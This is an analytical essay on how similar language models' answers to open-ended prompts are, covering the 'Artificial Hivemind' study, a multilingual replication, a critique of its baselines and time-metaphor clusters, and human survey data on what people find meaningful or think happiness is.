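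A model's strength does not fully explain how similar its answers are. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, exceeded 0.8 on 64 prompts and its o3-mini on 69, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o did so on 87. But three of the six Qwen3 models, which can also reason before answering, did so on more than 80, so these results do not establish that reasoning makes answers more varied.

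Jiang and colleagues also tested whether more open prompts produce more varied answers. They called a prompt highly open if any of its three human judges had chosen "more than 20" reasonable answers. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.800 for the highly open prompts and 0.837 for the rest. They take this as a sign that more open prompts don't necessarily bring more diverse responses. But answers to the highly open prompts were more varied, as one would expect, and the crude sorting rule may have made the difference look smaller than it is. A single generous judge could move a prompt into the highly open group, and judges of the same prompt sometimes chose opposite ends of the scale.

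### Different models on the same prompt

The average similarity between two different models among the 25 ranges from 0.71 to 0.82. The table shows part of Jiang and colleagues' full results, with cosines rounded to three places. Where a model is paired with itself, the figure measures how similar its repeated answers are to one another.

| | GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
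|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.882 | 0.814 | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 0.814 | 0.863 | 0.776 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.857 | 0.754 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.754 | 0.887 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.769 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.721 | 0.713 |

Each of the four models in the columns gives answers that are more similar to one another than to any other model's answers. So by this measure, switching models produces a more different answer than asking the same model again. Switching from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 lowers the similarity by 0.07, and switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers it by 0.13.

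The division of Rao's quadratic entropy into a part within models and a part between them makes this more exact. Take a pool with equal numbers of answers from models A and B, and write $s_{AA}$ and $s_{BB}$ for each model's similarity with itself and $s_{AB}$ for the similarity between them. To a close approximation,

$$Q_{\text{within}}=1-\frac{s_{AA}+s_{BB}}{2},\qquad Q_{\text{between}}=\frac{s_{AA}+s_{BB}-2s_{AB}}{4}$$

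In the mixed pool of answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, variation within the individual models contributes 0.128 to the spread and the difference between the models contributes 0.029, or about 19 percent of the total. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures are 0.116 and 0.067, so the difference between the models accounts for about 37 percent.

That second figure doesn't quite fit the word "hivemind", because the between part would be close to zero if two models gave interchangeable answers. But an embedding also reflects tone, length and layout, and these may explain more of the extra distance between GPT-4o and Claude than different ideas do.

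A model's developer is a poor guide to which other models it resembles. GPT-4o is closer to DeepSeek-V3 (0.814) than to OpenAI's own GPT-4 Turbo (0.790), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to DeepSeek-V3 (0.760) than to the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet (0.753). Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's paid Qwen models tend to resemble even models from other families. They suggest that shared data sources or training on other models' text could explain this, but the companies don't disclose enough for anyone to check.

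Averages might also hide a few answers that nearly every model gives. The 50 most similar answers to each prompt, out of 1,250 from 25 models, came from about 8 models on average, and from more than 10 for some prompts. If the models' answers didn't overlap at all, all 50 would come from a single model, while 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22. The most similar answers therefore come from more than one company, but most models contribute none of them.

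A model's answers can be more similar to another model's answers than to each other. The smallest Qwen2 model has a similarity of 0.652 with itself and 0.665 with a Qwen1.5 model of 1.8 billion parameters. This can happen when one model's answers vary widely and the other's cluster tightly near the middle of that range. When similarity between two models exceeds one model's similarity with itself, it may therefore reflect that model's inconsistency as much as the pair's agreement.

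Different models' answers are sometimes similar in wording as well as content. When asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Human-written advertising copy is also formulaic, so models may share less wording on other kinds of prompts.

### Rewording the prompt

People rarely word a question the same way twice, and models might repeat their answers only because the wording is fixed. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 30 of their prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each, and a model judge checked that they kept the original meaning. Then 42 models gave 20 answers to each original and paraphrase.

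Answers to the same original prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to the original and to its paraphrases. Rewording made a difference of 0.04, which is less than switching from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 made, though that comparison is loose because it rests on different sets of prompts and models. In one example, every printed answer still compared time to a river after the request for a metaphor was reworded. In another, many answers shared little more than the word "profound" in the first sentence.

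This suggests that someone who rewords a question about the meaning of life will mostly get the same answer. It isn't evidence about related questions with different meanings. For example, a model could answer "What makes a life successful?" and "What makes a life good?" quite differently.

### Whether people agree on the best answer

Similar answers would be less worrying if one answer were clearly best and all the models had found it. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements that bear on this. For 50 of the prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses. The raters often disagreed about which response in a pair was better, and for some pairs their votes spread almost evenly across the options.

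The disagreement makes a single best answer unlikely for many of these prompts, though some answers may still be better than others. The raters chose among answers that models had written, so if every model left out the same kind of answer, the raters could not have preferred it.

Jiang and colleagues used the same ratings to test automatic scores, including those from *reward models*, programs that predict how much people will like a response. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human raters. The scores agreed less well with people's ratings when responses were similar in quality or divided the raters. Jiang and colleagues worry that if a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, training will push the model towards one of them. This could plausibly make answers more repetitive, but they didn't train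 a model to test it. Some of the weaker agreement on responses of similar quality is also expected, because correlations tend to weaken when extreme cases are left out.

### A partial replication in thirteen languages

The original study used only English prompts. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, repeated much of its design in 13 languages. They kept the 50 answers per prompt, the sampling settings and the embedding model, but took 30 new prompts in each language from OpenAssistant, a dataset of volunteer-written questions and answers. This gave them about three human answers per prompt. All 23 of their models are *open-weight*, meaning the developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

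Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for two answers from different models and 0.657 for two answers from different people. The two model figures are consistent with the English results.

The 0.857 figure measures similarity among one model's repeated answers, whereas 0.657 measures similarity among different people's answers, since no volunteer was asked the same question fifty times. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. This is a fair point about influence, but it doesn't show that a model is more repetitive than a person. Comparing different models with different people is more even, and gives 0.750 against 0.657. The models' answers were more alike than the human answers in 12 of the 13 languages, while the human answers were more alike in Basque.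 The models were also more alike in 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models.

They also repeated the single-model comparison with two other embedding models, and with a measure that uses none, to check whether the result depends on the embedding model. That measure, the Jaccard overlap of character sequences, divides the number of four-character sequences two texts share by the number found in either. It doesn't require splitting text into words, so it also works in Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

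| Measure | Same model | Different people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embedding, as in the English study | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 embedding | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| Four-character overlap | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |

The difference was positive in every language under every measure, so it does not depend on one embedding. Length could still explain it, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the volunteers' averaged 585. Cutting every text to its first 500 characters changed the overlap result only slightly, from 0.141 to 0.138. But the cut shortened 80 percent of the model answers and only 38 percent of the human ones, so it mostly compared the openings of model answers with complete human answers. Because models often open in formulaic ways, a fairer test would ask them for short answers instead of cutting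 long ones.

Davey and colleagues also found that in languages other than English, Google's smallest Gemma models looked diverse because their text had broken down into incoherent strings, so at least some of the variety in small models is an illusion. But incoherence doesn't seem to be the full explanation. The researchers measured how well each model translates into each language and found that better translators had a larger gap between model and human similarity. This held after they dropped the cases in which a model often failed to write in the right language. A language's amount of Wikipedia text, its grammatical complexity and the number of tokens it needs did not reliably predict the gap. The data are observational, so they don't show that competence itself reduces variety. Larger and better-trained models may have gone through more of some other process that reduces it.

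This multilingual study doesn't test whether models give people in different cultures the same account of success. The volunteers wrote separate prompts in each language, and the researchers compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt. A model could praise family duty in Japanese and personal freedom in Spanish and still score as highly repetitive in both languages.

The study also provides little evidence about newer models. It includes the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Aya Expanse families, which already appear in the English study, and leaves out the proprietary models that most people use.

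### The good-life prompts in Infinity-Chat

Some of the open-ended queries in Infinity-Chat may concern how to live. GPT-4o labelled 3.5 percent of them (roughly 900) as philosophical and 4.1 percent (roughly 1,100) as requests for personal advice. These shares can't simply be added, because a query could have several labels and had between two and three on average. People agreed with the automatic labels only about 75 percent of the time.

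Neither label matches good-life questions very closely. The philosophical examples that Jiang and colleagues print include "How do I understand what I want?", which is a good-life question, but also "Is it impossible to know everything?", which is about knowledge. One example of personal advice is about whether to help pay for a girlfriend's house. A 60-year-old who hasn't "achieved anything" asks what they have missed out on, which is clearly a question about success in life, but it appears under "ambiguous everyday questions", a category with 2.6 percent of the queries.

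The filtering probably reduced the number of such questions further, because the dataset keeps only short, single messages. A person wondering what to do with their life may write at length or over many messages.

Jiang and colleagues list about fifty sample prompts. Four are close to the subject of the good life, but they differ a good deal in what they leave the model to decide.

| Prompt | What the user has already settled |
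|---|---|
| "Name one meaning of life." | That the answer should give one meaning |
| An example of a life goal related to self-image | That the goal concerns how one sees oneself |
| A motto for a social media page on success, wealth and self-help | That success belongs with wealth and self-improvement |
| A paragraph on introspection, with guidance on listening to yourself more than to others | That one's own judgement comes before other people's |

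Only "Name one meaning of life" is fully a question about the good life. The last prompt practically dictates the individualist template, since any model that follows it will make the individual the authority. A hundred answers that agree on this would therefore show only that the models follow instructions, not what their own leanings are. A researcher could learn more by also requesting a paragraph on why people should heed their elders more than themselves, and checking whether models comply as readily. The motto and life-goal prompts have the same problem to a lesser degree.

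The list gives examples from the whole dataset and doesn't mark which of them were given to the models. The motto prompt evidently was, because Jiang and colleagues quote two of the sampled answers. Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Success, wealth and self-improvement all come from the user's request, so the models mainly added "Empower Your Journey." The identical wording is still striking at a temperature of 1, but Alibaba developed both models, so the match is weak evidence of convergence between developers.

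Similarity varied too much between prompts for the averages over all 100 to predict how similar answers to "Name one meaning of life" would be. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged above 0.9 on 51 prompts but between 0.5 and 0.6 on two, and o1 averaged between 0.3 and 0.4 on three. Answers about the meaning of life could plausibly be very similar or quite varied. The question allows many answers, as do the prompts with lower similarity, but it is also very familiar, so models may have learned a stock reply.

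The wording of a question also affects how to interpret high similarity among the answers. "Name one meaning of life" requires a single answer, so high similarity would suggest that the models make the same choice. High similarity among answers to "What makes a life successful?" might only mean that the models list the same options, because the question doesn't require them to choose one.

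## What a stricter baseline leaves of the finding

A researcher who finds a mean similarity of 0.8 among answers needs to compare it with a *baseline*, or null, which is the similarity to expect without the convergence being tested. In their September 2026 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the hivemind study's baseline was so low that almost any set of on-topic answers would exceed it.

They built a stricter baseline from 43 open-weight models' answers to 50 of the original prompts. Jiang and colleagues had shared the models' answers with them privately. They also collected 9,000 new metaphors on twelve topics from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them newer than the models in the original study. Their results therefore describe open-ended prompts in general, and metaphors above all.

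### Why unrelated prompts make a weak comparison

The original study compared its cosines only with those between answers to different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues remeasured these and found a median of about 0.11. A cosine of 0.8 was higher than 99.95 percent of them, so a pair of answers that reaches 0.8 looks remarkable against this baseline.

One of these pairs consists of a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. The two texts share no topic, vocabulary or format, whereas two answers to the same prompt share all three even if their ideas differ. For example, "A successful life is one spent raising kind children" and "a successful life is one spent winning championships" (both invented) disagree about success, but they are much more similar to each other than either is to a bread recipe.

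Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the measurement, so the dispute is about what the similarity means. In their new metaphors, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, which fits the original report and gives no sign that newer models repeat themselves less. But a mean near 0.8 doesn't show whether every answer rephrases one idea or some express different ones.

### A baseline made of different ideas

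Schaeffer and colleagues instead compare answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Such pairs have the same subject and roughly the same length and tone, so their similarity shows how much similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

For all 50 prompts, they found these pairs by grouping the embeddings into clusters and taking answers from different clusters. For 15 of the prompts, they also had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and label each with one core idea, then took pairs with different labels.

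The table compares the results with Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs. The figures for those pairs come from a test of min-p, a sampling method that discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the figures were at least as high under the study's usual settings.

| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
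| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different idea labels | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (min-p) | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

Two answers can therefore have a similarity above 0.8 and still express different ideas. But same-prompt pairs in general exceed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as the pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as the pairs with different labels, so part of the original effect remains. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratios are only 1.3 and 1.5.

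These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much agreement in ideas is left. Suppose a share $s$ of same-prompt pairs express the same idea, and a share $d$ of different-idea pairs exceed 0.8. Even if every same-idea pair exceeds 0.8, the overall share above that level can't be more than $s+(1-s)d$. Since the overall share was 0.612,

$$s\ge\frac{0.612-d}{1-d}$$

This gives a minimum of 43 percent with the clusters ($d=0.32$) and about 52 percent with the labels ($d=0.20$). Half of all pairs would share an idea if about 70 percent of the answers gave the same idea and the rest each gave a different one, which would still be a lot of agreement. The estimate assumes that pairs with different ideas reach a similarity of 0.8 equally often in both collections, which nobody has checked. If many of the pairs behind the 61.2 percent came from a single model, a shared style could have raised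 their similarity, in which case the true minimum would be lower.

The stricter baseline weakens the claim that different models give similar answers more than the claim that one model repeats itself. In the original study, responses from the same model had similarities of 0.86 to 0.89 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well above the 0.72 typical of different ideas. Average similarities between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so the lowest were no higher than that baseline. The comparison is loose because the baseline comes from other models and only half the prompts, but it suggests that the hivemind claim is better supported for repetition within a model than for similarity between models.

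Low similarity between two models' answers doesn't prove that their ideas differ. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* that models share meaning but differ in form, and that embedding similarity obscures this distinction.

### Whether the new baseline is too strict

A defender of the original study could reply that the new baseline removes some of the convergence it should measure. All the different-idea pairs come from language models, so if models share a writing style that people don't, that style raises the baseline and is counted as an ordinary effect of answering the same prompt.

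Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test part of it. For answers to different prompts, the median similarity was 0.111 within one model and 0.109 between models, so a model's own style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. Style could still matter when the topic is the same, and a habit common to all models would raise both figures equally. Only human answers to the same prompts could resolve the problem. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026), announcing the study's best-paper award, supposes that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses, but the study collected no human metaphors to check this.

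The baseline also depends on how answers are sorted into ideas. The clustering method HDBSCAN gave usable groups for only 16 of the 50 prompts, and for the other 34 the researchers switched to a method that always made five clusters. Using three or eight clusters instead changed the overall median only slightly, to 0.715 or 0.728. A more basic problem is that the clusters come from the same embeddings as the similarities, so they may separate styles instead of ideas. The idea labels avoid this problem and give a median close to the clusters'. But labels that divide ideas too finely would also raise the baseline, because some pairs that share an idea would count as different.

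The baseline also varies greatly from prompt to prompt. With the clusters, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. It was above 0.7 for 30 of the 50 prompts and above 0.8 for 11. A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore demanding for some prompts, but for those 11 even different ideas typically pass it.

Schaeffer and colleagues report this spread across prompts but don't give a figure for each prompt, so "Name one meaning of life" has no published baseline. Any study of good-life questions would have to measure its own and decide what counts as a different answer. "Find work you love" and "find a person you love" are different ideas, but both may rest on the view that each person decides what matters. A baseline for stance would need pairs of answers that differ on who decides what matters, such as an answer that appeals to the reader's own choice and one that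 appeals to God's commands.

### Two clusters or one river

The best-known example in the original study is a two-dimensional map of answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The first version of the paper said that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The press repeated the claim, as in The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, which reported that "only two dominant clusters emerged".

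The map came from *principal component analysis*, which finds the perpendicular directions in which the embeddings vary most. It plots only the first two directions and leaves out the variation in all the others. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, the first two account for only 18 to 19 percent of the variance, depending on the embedding model. Reaching 90 percent takes 152 directions with one model and 186 with the other. Answers that overlap on the map could therefore be far apart in the full space. When Schaeffer and colleagues drew the same kind of map for their new answers, they saw many groupings.

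The spread of variance over many directions counts against there being two tight groups, which would concentrate the variance in a few. It isn't evidence of varied ideas, because sentence embeddings normally vary in many directions.

Schaeffer and colleagues then applied the three clustering methods to the full embeddings. The table gives the number of clusters each method found among the time metaphors. The last column is based on 15 of the original 43 models at a time, so that the older and newer collections are the same size.

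| Method | 15 newer models (750 answers) | 43 original models (2,150 answers) | 15 of the original models (750 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Mises-Fisher mixture | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral eigengap | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

The first two columns contradict the claim of two clusters, but the last column is less clear. With equal numbers of answers, two of the three methods find about two clusters in the original data. The mixture model finds many more, but it can split groups too finely. On the full original collection, some settings also give exactly two. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to coarse settings. However, one of these cases uses the original study's embedding model and allows clusters as small as 10 answers, while their main analysis requires at least 15. The clustering evidence against the claim is therefore weaker than they suggest.

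Labels give firmer evidence because they come from the text. Claude Fable 5 read the answers in batches and labeled everything each answer compared time to, adding new labels as needed. An answer with several comparisons counts in more than one row below.

| What the answer compares time to | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
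| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |

The original answers have one dominant idea, the river, and many rare ones, including weaving. Of the 1,995 original answers that made only one comparison, 92 percent used a river and 13 answers used weaving. This is a convincing correction to the paper, but it doesn't help the models much, because a pool in which nine answers in ten mention a river is more uniform than one with two substantial clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues say plainly that they don't claim the answers are diverse.

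Schaeffer and colleagues' test also has gaps. The 43 models they received are not the 25 used for the published map, which included well-known proprietary models. The printed prompt asked for a metaphor "about time", but the one the models received said "involving time". The wording probably matters little, because when they tried both versions on 13 of their newer models, HDBSCAN found ten clusters each time.

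Answers can also share an image but differ in their claims. The newer answers contain an average of four claims about time each, such as that no moment can be kept. Within the river metaphors, the claims are about as varied as they would be if there were 15 different claims, all equally common. How similar the answers are therefore depends on whether one compares their images or their claims. Two answers about the good life could likewise both praise family, one because it makes people happy and the other because people owe it their loyalty.

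### How menu answers change the count

The count of ideas depends just as much on menu answers. Leaving them out of the newer time metaphors cuts the effective number of comparisons from 6.23 to 1.86. Menus are 18 percent of the answers but contain half of all the comparisons, at 4.6 each.

A compromise is to count only the first comparison in each menu. Schaeffer and colleagues publish the counts needed to calculate this but not the result, which is about 2.6.

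| What to count | River's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison in every answer | 49% | 6.23 |
| The first comparison in every answer | 76% | 2.6 |
| Only answers with a single comparison | 85% | 1.86 |

None of these is simply the correct figure. The first gives extra weight to models that write long lists. The last leaves out most of the answers from three Gemini models, which wrote 125 of the 132 menus. Only 34 percent of the menus opened with a river, and 32 percent opened with a sculptor, so the models that wrote them did favor the river less. Dropping the menus removes the padding but also hides this difference between models.

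One model distorted the count in the original collection. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview answered with long brainstorming lists, with about 26 comparisons per answer, so it supplied 36.8 percent of the comparisons but only 2.3 percent of the answers. Without it, the effective number for the whole collection falls from 7.11 to 2.05.

The problem could be worse for good-life questions. If nearly every model answers "What makes a life successful?" with a list, counting only committed answers would discard most of the pool. It would make more sense to measure how far whole lists overlap, and then to ask the models separately for a single answer, as "Name one meaning of life" does. Some models may still respond with a list, as the Gemini models did when asked for one metaphor.

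### Ambition, friendship, hope and love

Time was a favourable example for the hivemind claim because, of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, it had the highest similarity within models and its leading idea was the second most dominant. Four of the other topics (ambition, friendship, hope and love) might well come up in answers about the good life. But the prompts asked for metaphors, so the results show how models describe love rather than whether they think a good life needs it.

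The idea figures in the table come from 100 answers per topic, which Claude Fable 5 labelled by their core idea. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for two separate samples and averaged the results. They give the similarity within models directly. The similarity between models follows from their values of Rao's quadratic entropy. With $M$ models that give equal numbers of answers,

$$s_{\text{between}}=\frac{M(1-Q_{\text{pool}})-(1-Q_{\text{within}})}{M-1}$$

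For time, with $M=15$, $Q_{\text{pool}}=0.301$ and $Q_{\text{within}}=0.144$, the result is 0.69.

| Topic | Similarity within a model | Similarity between models | Share of the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.85 | 0.69 | 68% | 1.63 |
| Ambition | 0.83 | 0.68 | 30% | 3.83 |
| Friendship | 0.81 | 0.66 | 36% | 2.84 |
| Hope | 0.84 | 0.67 | 24% | 4.42 |
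| Love | 0.77 | 0.61 | 41% | 3.31 |

Cosine similarity alone can mislead about how often models repeat the same idea. The metaphors for hope have higher cosine similarity than those for love, both within models and between them, but the most common idea accounts for only 24 percent of the hope metaphors, compared with 41 percent of the love metaphors.

Across all twelve topics, the two kinds of measure agree moderately, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.69. The labels are rough. For example, the most common idea about ambition covered 34 percent of answers in one sample and 25 percent in the other. The effective number also leaves out any idea with fewer than ten answers, so it underestimates the variety.

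Even so, the gap between time and the other four topics is large. Nearly seven in ten time metaphors share a single idea, while no idea about ambition, friendship, hope or love accounts for half of the metaphors on its topic. If good-life answers resembled those four topics, they would cluster around a few ideas, either within each model or across models, with no single idea dominating. Good-life answers might instead resemble the time metaphors, since the meaning of life is also an old subject with well-known stock answers.

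On all five topics, answers from different models are clearly less similar to each other than answers from the same model are. This matches the original study.

### How many models share the closest answers

The critique also covers the finding that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt come from about 8 of the 25 models on average. Jiang and colleagues read this as a sign that different models often write very similar answers.

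Schaeffer and colleagues compare the 8 with a random draw of 50 answers from the pool of 1,250, as if it made no difference which model wrote them. A given model has a 12.5 percent chance of contributing none of them, so the expected number of models is

$$25\left(1-\frac{\binom{1200}{50}}{\binom{1250}{50}}\right)\approx 25\times 0.875\approx 21.9$$

The observed 8 lies between this figure and the 1 expected from entirely separate models, closer to the 1. Schaeffer and colleagues call this measurement the best designed in the original paper because it compares the models with each other directly. They also warn that the upper figure is only a rough guide, since the 50 most similar answers are not a random draw. A proper baseline would be the count for 25 writers known to be varied, which nobody has measured.

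The count also covers only 50 of the 1,250 answers in the pool, or 4 percent. If eight models occasionally write "The meaning of life is to find your own purpose" in almost the same words, those answers could fill the whole set of 50 even if the other 96 percent are about duty, God or children. A count of 8 would then show that several models sometimes give the same stock answer, but not how often.

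Word-for-word matches, such as the motto that two of Alibaba's models produced, have the same limitation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people who complete the phrase "as busy as a..." also often give identical answers.

### The revised text of the original study

Jiang and colleagues first posted their paper on 27 October 2025 and a revised version on 6 October 2026, the month after the critique. The revision is more careful on several of the disputed points. In the caption of the time-metaphor map, they now refer to "visually prominent regions" instead of two primary clusters. In the caption for the similarity scores, they describe the figure for unrelated prompts as "not a matched baseline". They also softened a passage in which they had concluded, from the test of min-p, that more general solutions were needed in model training.

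The abstract still reports a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect", and the paper still treats an average of 8 models among the closest answers as evidence of similarity between models, without giving a figure for full mixing. The main text doesn't mention Schaeffer and colleagues or explain why the paper changed, and the dates alone can't show whether the critique prompted the changes.

The revision settles the argument over the baseline more fully than the one over the metaphors. Both sides now describe the comparison with unrelated prompts as loose. But the body of the paper still refers to "two primary visual clusters", the second about weaving. That may describe the map fairly, though a reader could easily take weaving for a common answer, when only 3.3 percent of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could check were labeled as containing it.

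## How human answers to the same questions vary

Nine in ten of the time metaphors in the original study mention a river, but that figure alone doesn't show that language models are unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may have narrowed the range of human expression or may just be reproducing it. To find out which, a researcher would need to know how many people choose a river when asked for a metaphor for time.

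When asked about the good life, people also repeat each other about family, health and work. If a hundred model answers all praise those three things, the models might be repeating a narrow set of answers, or they might be fairly summarizing what most people care about.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, people and models would have to answer the same question at about the same length. Each person should answer only once, since a few prolific writers could otherwise make a group look more repetitive than it is. Researchers would also need some assurance that a person wrote each human answer.

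Asking people and models the same question is hard. Surveys usually ask people about their own lives, but a model has no children or job to find meaningful, so it tends to answer about people in general. A fair study would also ask people the general question, such as "What makes a person's life meaningful?"

It has become hard to confirm that people wrote the answers collected for a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which online workers answered three prompts, but they didn't use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Using those answers would have meant partly comparing models with models, which could hide a real difference between models and people. They recommend attention checks and verifying where each text came from.

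Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, took some of these precautions in a study of creativity tests. They recruited 114 people through Prolific and removed 12 who had finished in under five minutes or failed attention checks. The average participant took 19 minutes. They also repeated part of the analysis on older answers that other researchers had collected in person, before language models were in wide use. But these answers were public, so the models may have trained on them, which could make the models' answers look more human.

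The safest human answers to good-life questions are therefore old ones. The two large collections below predate ChatGPT, although neither team asked any models the question it asked people.

### What people find meaningful

In early 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies an open question about meaning in their lives (Silver, van Kessel and colleagues, *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, 2021). In 16 of them, interviewers asked by phone, "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?" Americans typed their answers to a longer online version that asked them to reflect first and to say what keeps them going.

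Coders then marked each answer using 20 codes, and an answer could have several. Most of the codes were topics, such as family or work, and the table shows eight of these. The median is the middle value among the 17 places.

| Topic | Median share who mention it | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and children | 38% | 15% (Taiwan) | 56% (Australia) |
| Occupation and career | 25% | 6% (South Korea) | 43% (Italy) |
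| Material well-being | 19% | 12% (UK) | 42% (Spain) |
| Friends and community | 18% | 3% (South Korea) | 28% (Australia) |
| Physical and mental health | 17% | 6% (Taiwan) | 48% (Spain) |
| Society and institutions | 14% | 4% (Japan) | 38% (Taiwan) |
| Freedom and independence | 12% | 5% (UK and Singapore) | 20% (Netherlands) |
| Spirituality, faith and religion | 2% | under 1% (Japan) | 15% (US) |

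Family was the most common answer in 14 of the 17 places. The exceptions were Spain (health), South Korea (material well-being) and Taiwan (society and institutions). Yet in most of these places, more than half of people didn't mention family. At the median share of 38 percent, two randomly chosen people would both mention it only about 14 percent of the time (0.38²). A model that mentioned family every time would match the human ranking, but its answers would be much more uniform than people's.

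These shares are percentages of everyone surveyed, including people who gave no usable answer, who were 1 percent of the sample in Spain but 23 percent in the United States. Since a model nearly always answers, its answers are better compared with the shares among people who gave a usable answer. Leaving out the others raises the share for family from 49 to 64 percent in the United States, the highest of the 17, and the median from 38 to about 41 percent.

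The length of answers matters more. The average answer had 8 words in the UK, 18 in Australia and New Zealand, and 31 in the United States. In the median country, about a third of people named only one topic, but 62 percent of South Koreans did. The shares for all 16 specific topics add up to an average of 2.4 topics per adult in Spain and 0.9 in South Korea. This must explain some of the difference between the 48 percent of people who mentioned health in Spain and the 17 percent who did in South Korea. Silver and colleagues report rankings alongside percentages for the same reason.

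Models write far more than any of these people did. In the thirteen-language study of model answers to general prompts, the average answer had 2,337 characters, whereas eight English words have about 50. An answer that long has room for family, work, health and friends, and people who wrote several hundred words would probably mention the same topics. Longer answers also include rarer topics. For example, people who mentioned pets generally mentioned one to four other things as well. Comparing a model's essay with a Briton's eight words would therefore mostly measure the difference in length.

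The effective number of ideas doesn't apply directly to this survey, because the formula needs shares that add up to 100 percent and the Spanish shares add up to 243 percent. Dividing each share by the total would fix the sum, but the result would describe mentions instead of people, which is the same problem that menu answers cause. To avoid it, a researcher would need to know which topics occurred together in each answer, and the published percentages don't include that.

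Silver and colleagues' coding is reliable enough to reuse. They measured agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was between 0.70 and 0.77 for whole sets of codes, and 0.98 for family among the coders of English answers. Applying the same codebook to model answers would show whether models name the same things as people, but none of the 20 codes covers who decides what makes a life meaningful, so stance would need separate coding.

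### What people think happiness is

Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016), in *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, asked a different question about the good life, "What is happiness for you?" Their 2,799 participants were adults aged 30 to 60 living in cities in 12 countries. Each sample had about 216 people, and India had two samples. The samples were not random, but the researchers balanced each one by age, gender and education. They split every answer into units of meaning, kept up to six per person, and coded 7,551 units.

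About two thirds of the participants described happiness as a state of mind. Inner harmony was the most common of these states, at almost 30 percent of the psychological answers. *Psychometric properties of the Harmony in Life Scale* reports that an earlier multi-country study by Delle Fave's team found 25.4 percent for harmony or balance. Family and other relationships were the most common answers about circumstances. Forty-eight people replied that happiness doesn't exist.

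The countries again differ a great deal. Family appeared in the answers of 61 percent of Norwegians but only 10 percent of Argentinians, and other relationships in 54 percent and 6 percent. But Norwegians named an average of 3.0 of the ten categories, compared with 1.2 for Argentinians, so they mentioned most categories more often, and the gap on family doesn't show that Argentinians care less about their families. The exceptions were religion, which few people in either country mentioned, and states of mind, which 77 percent of Argentinians and 58 percent of Norwegians mentioned.

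Differences within a country can be just as large, so a single baseline for India would hide regional variation. In the sample from Tamil Nadu, in southern India, 16 percent mentioned spirituality or religion, the highest share in the study, compared with 1 percent in the sample from the New Delhi area, the lowest.

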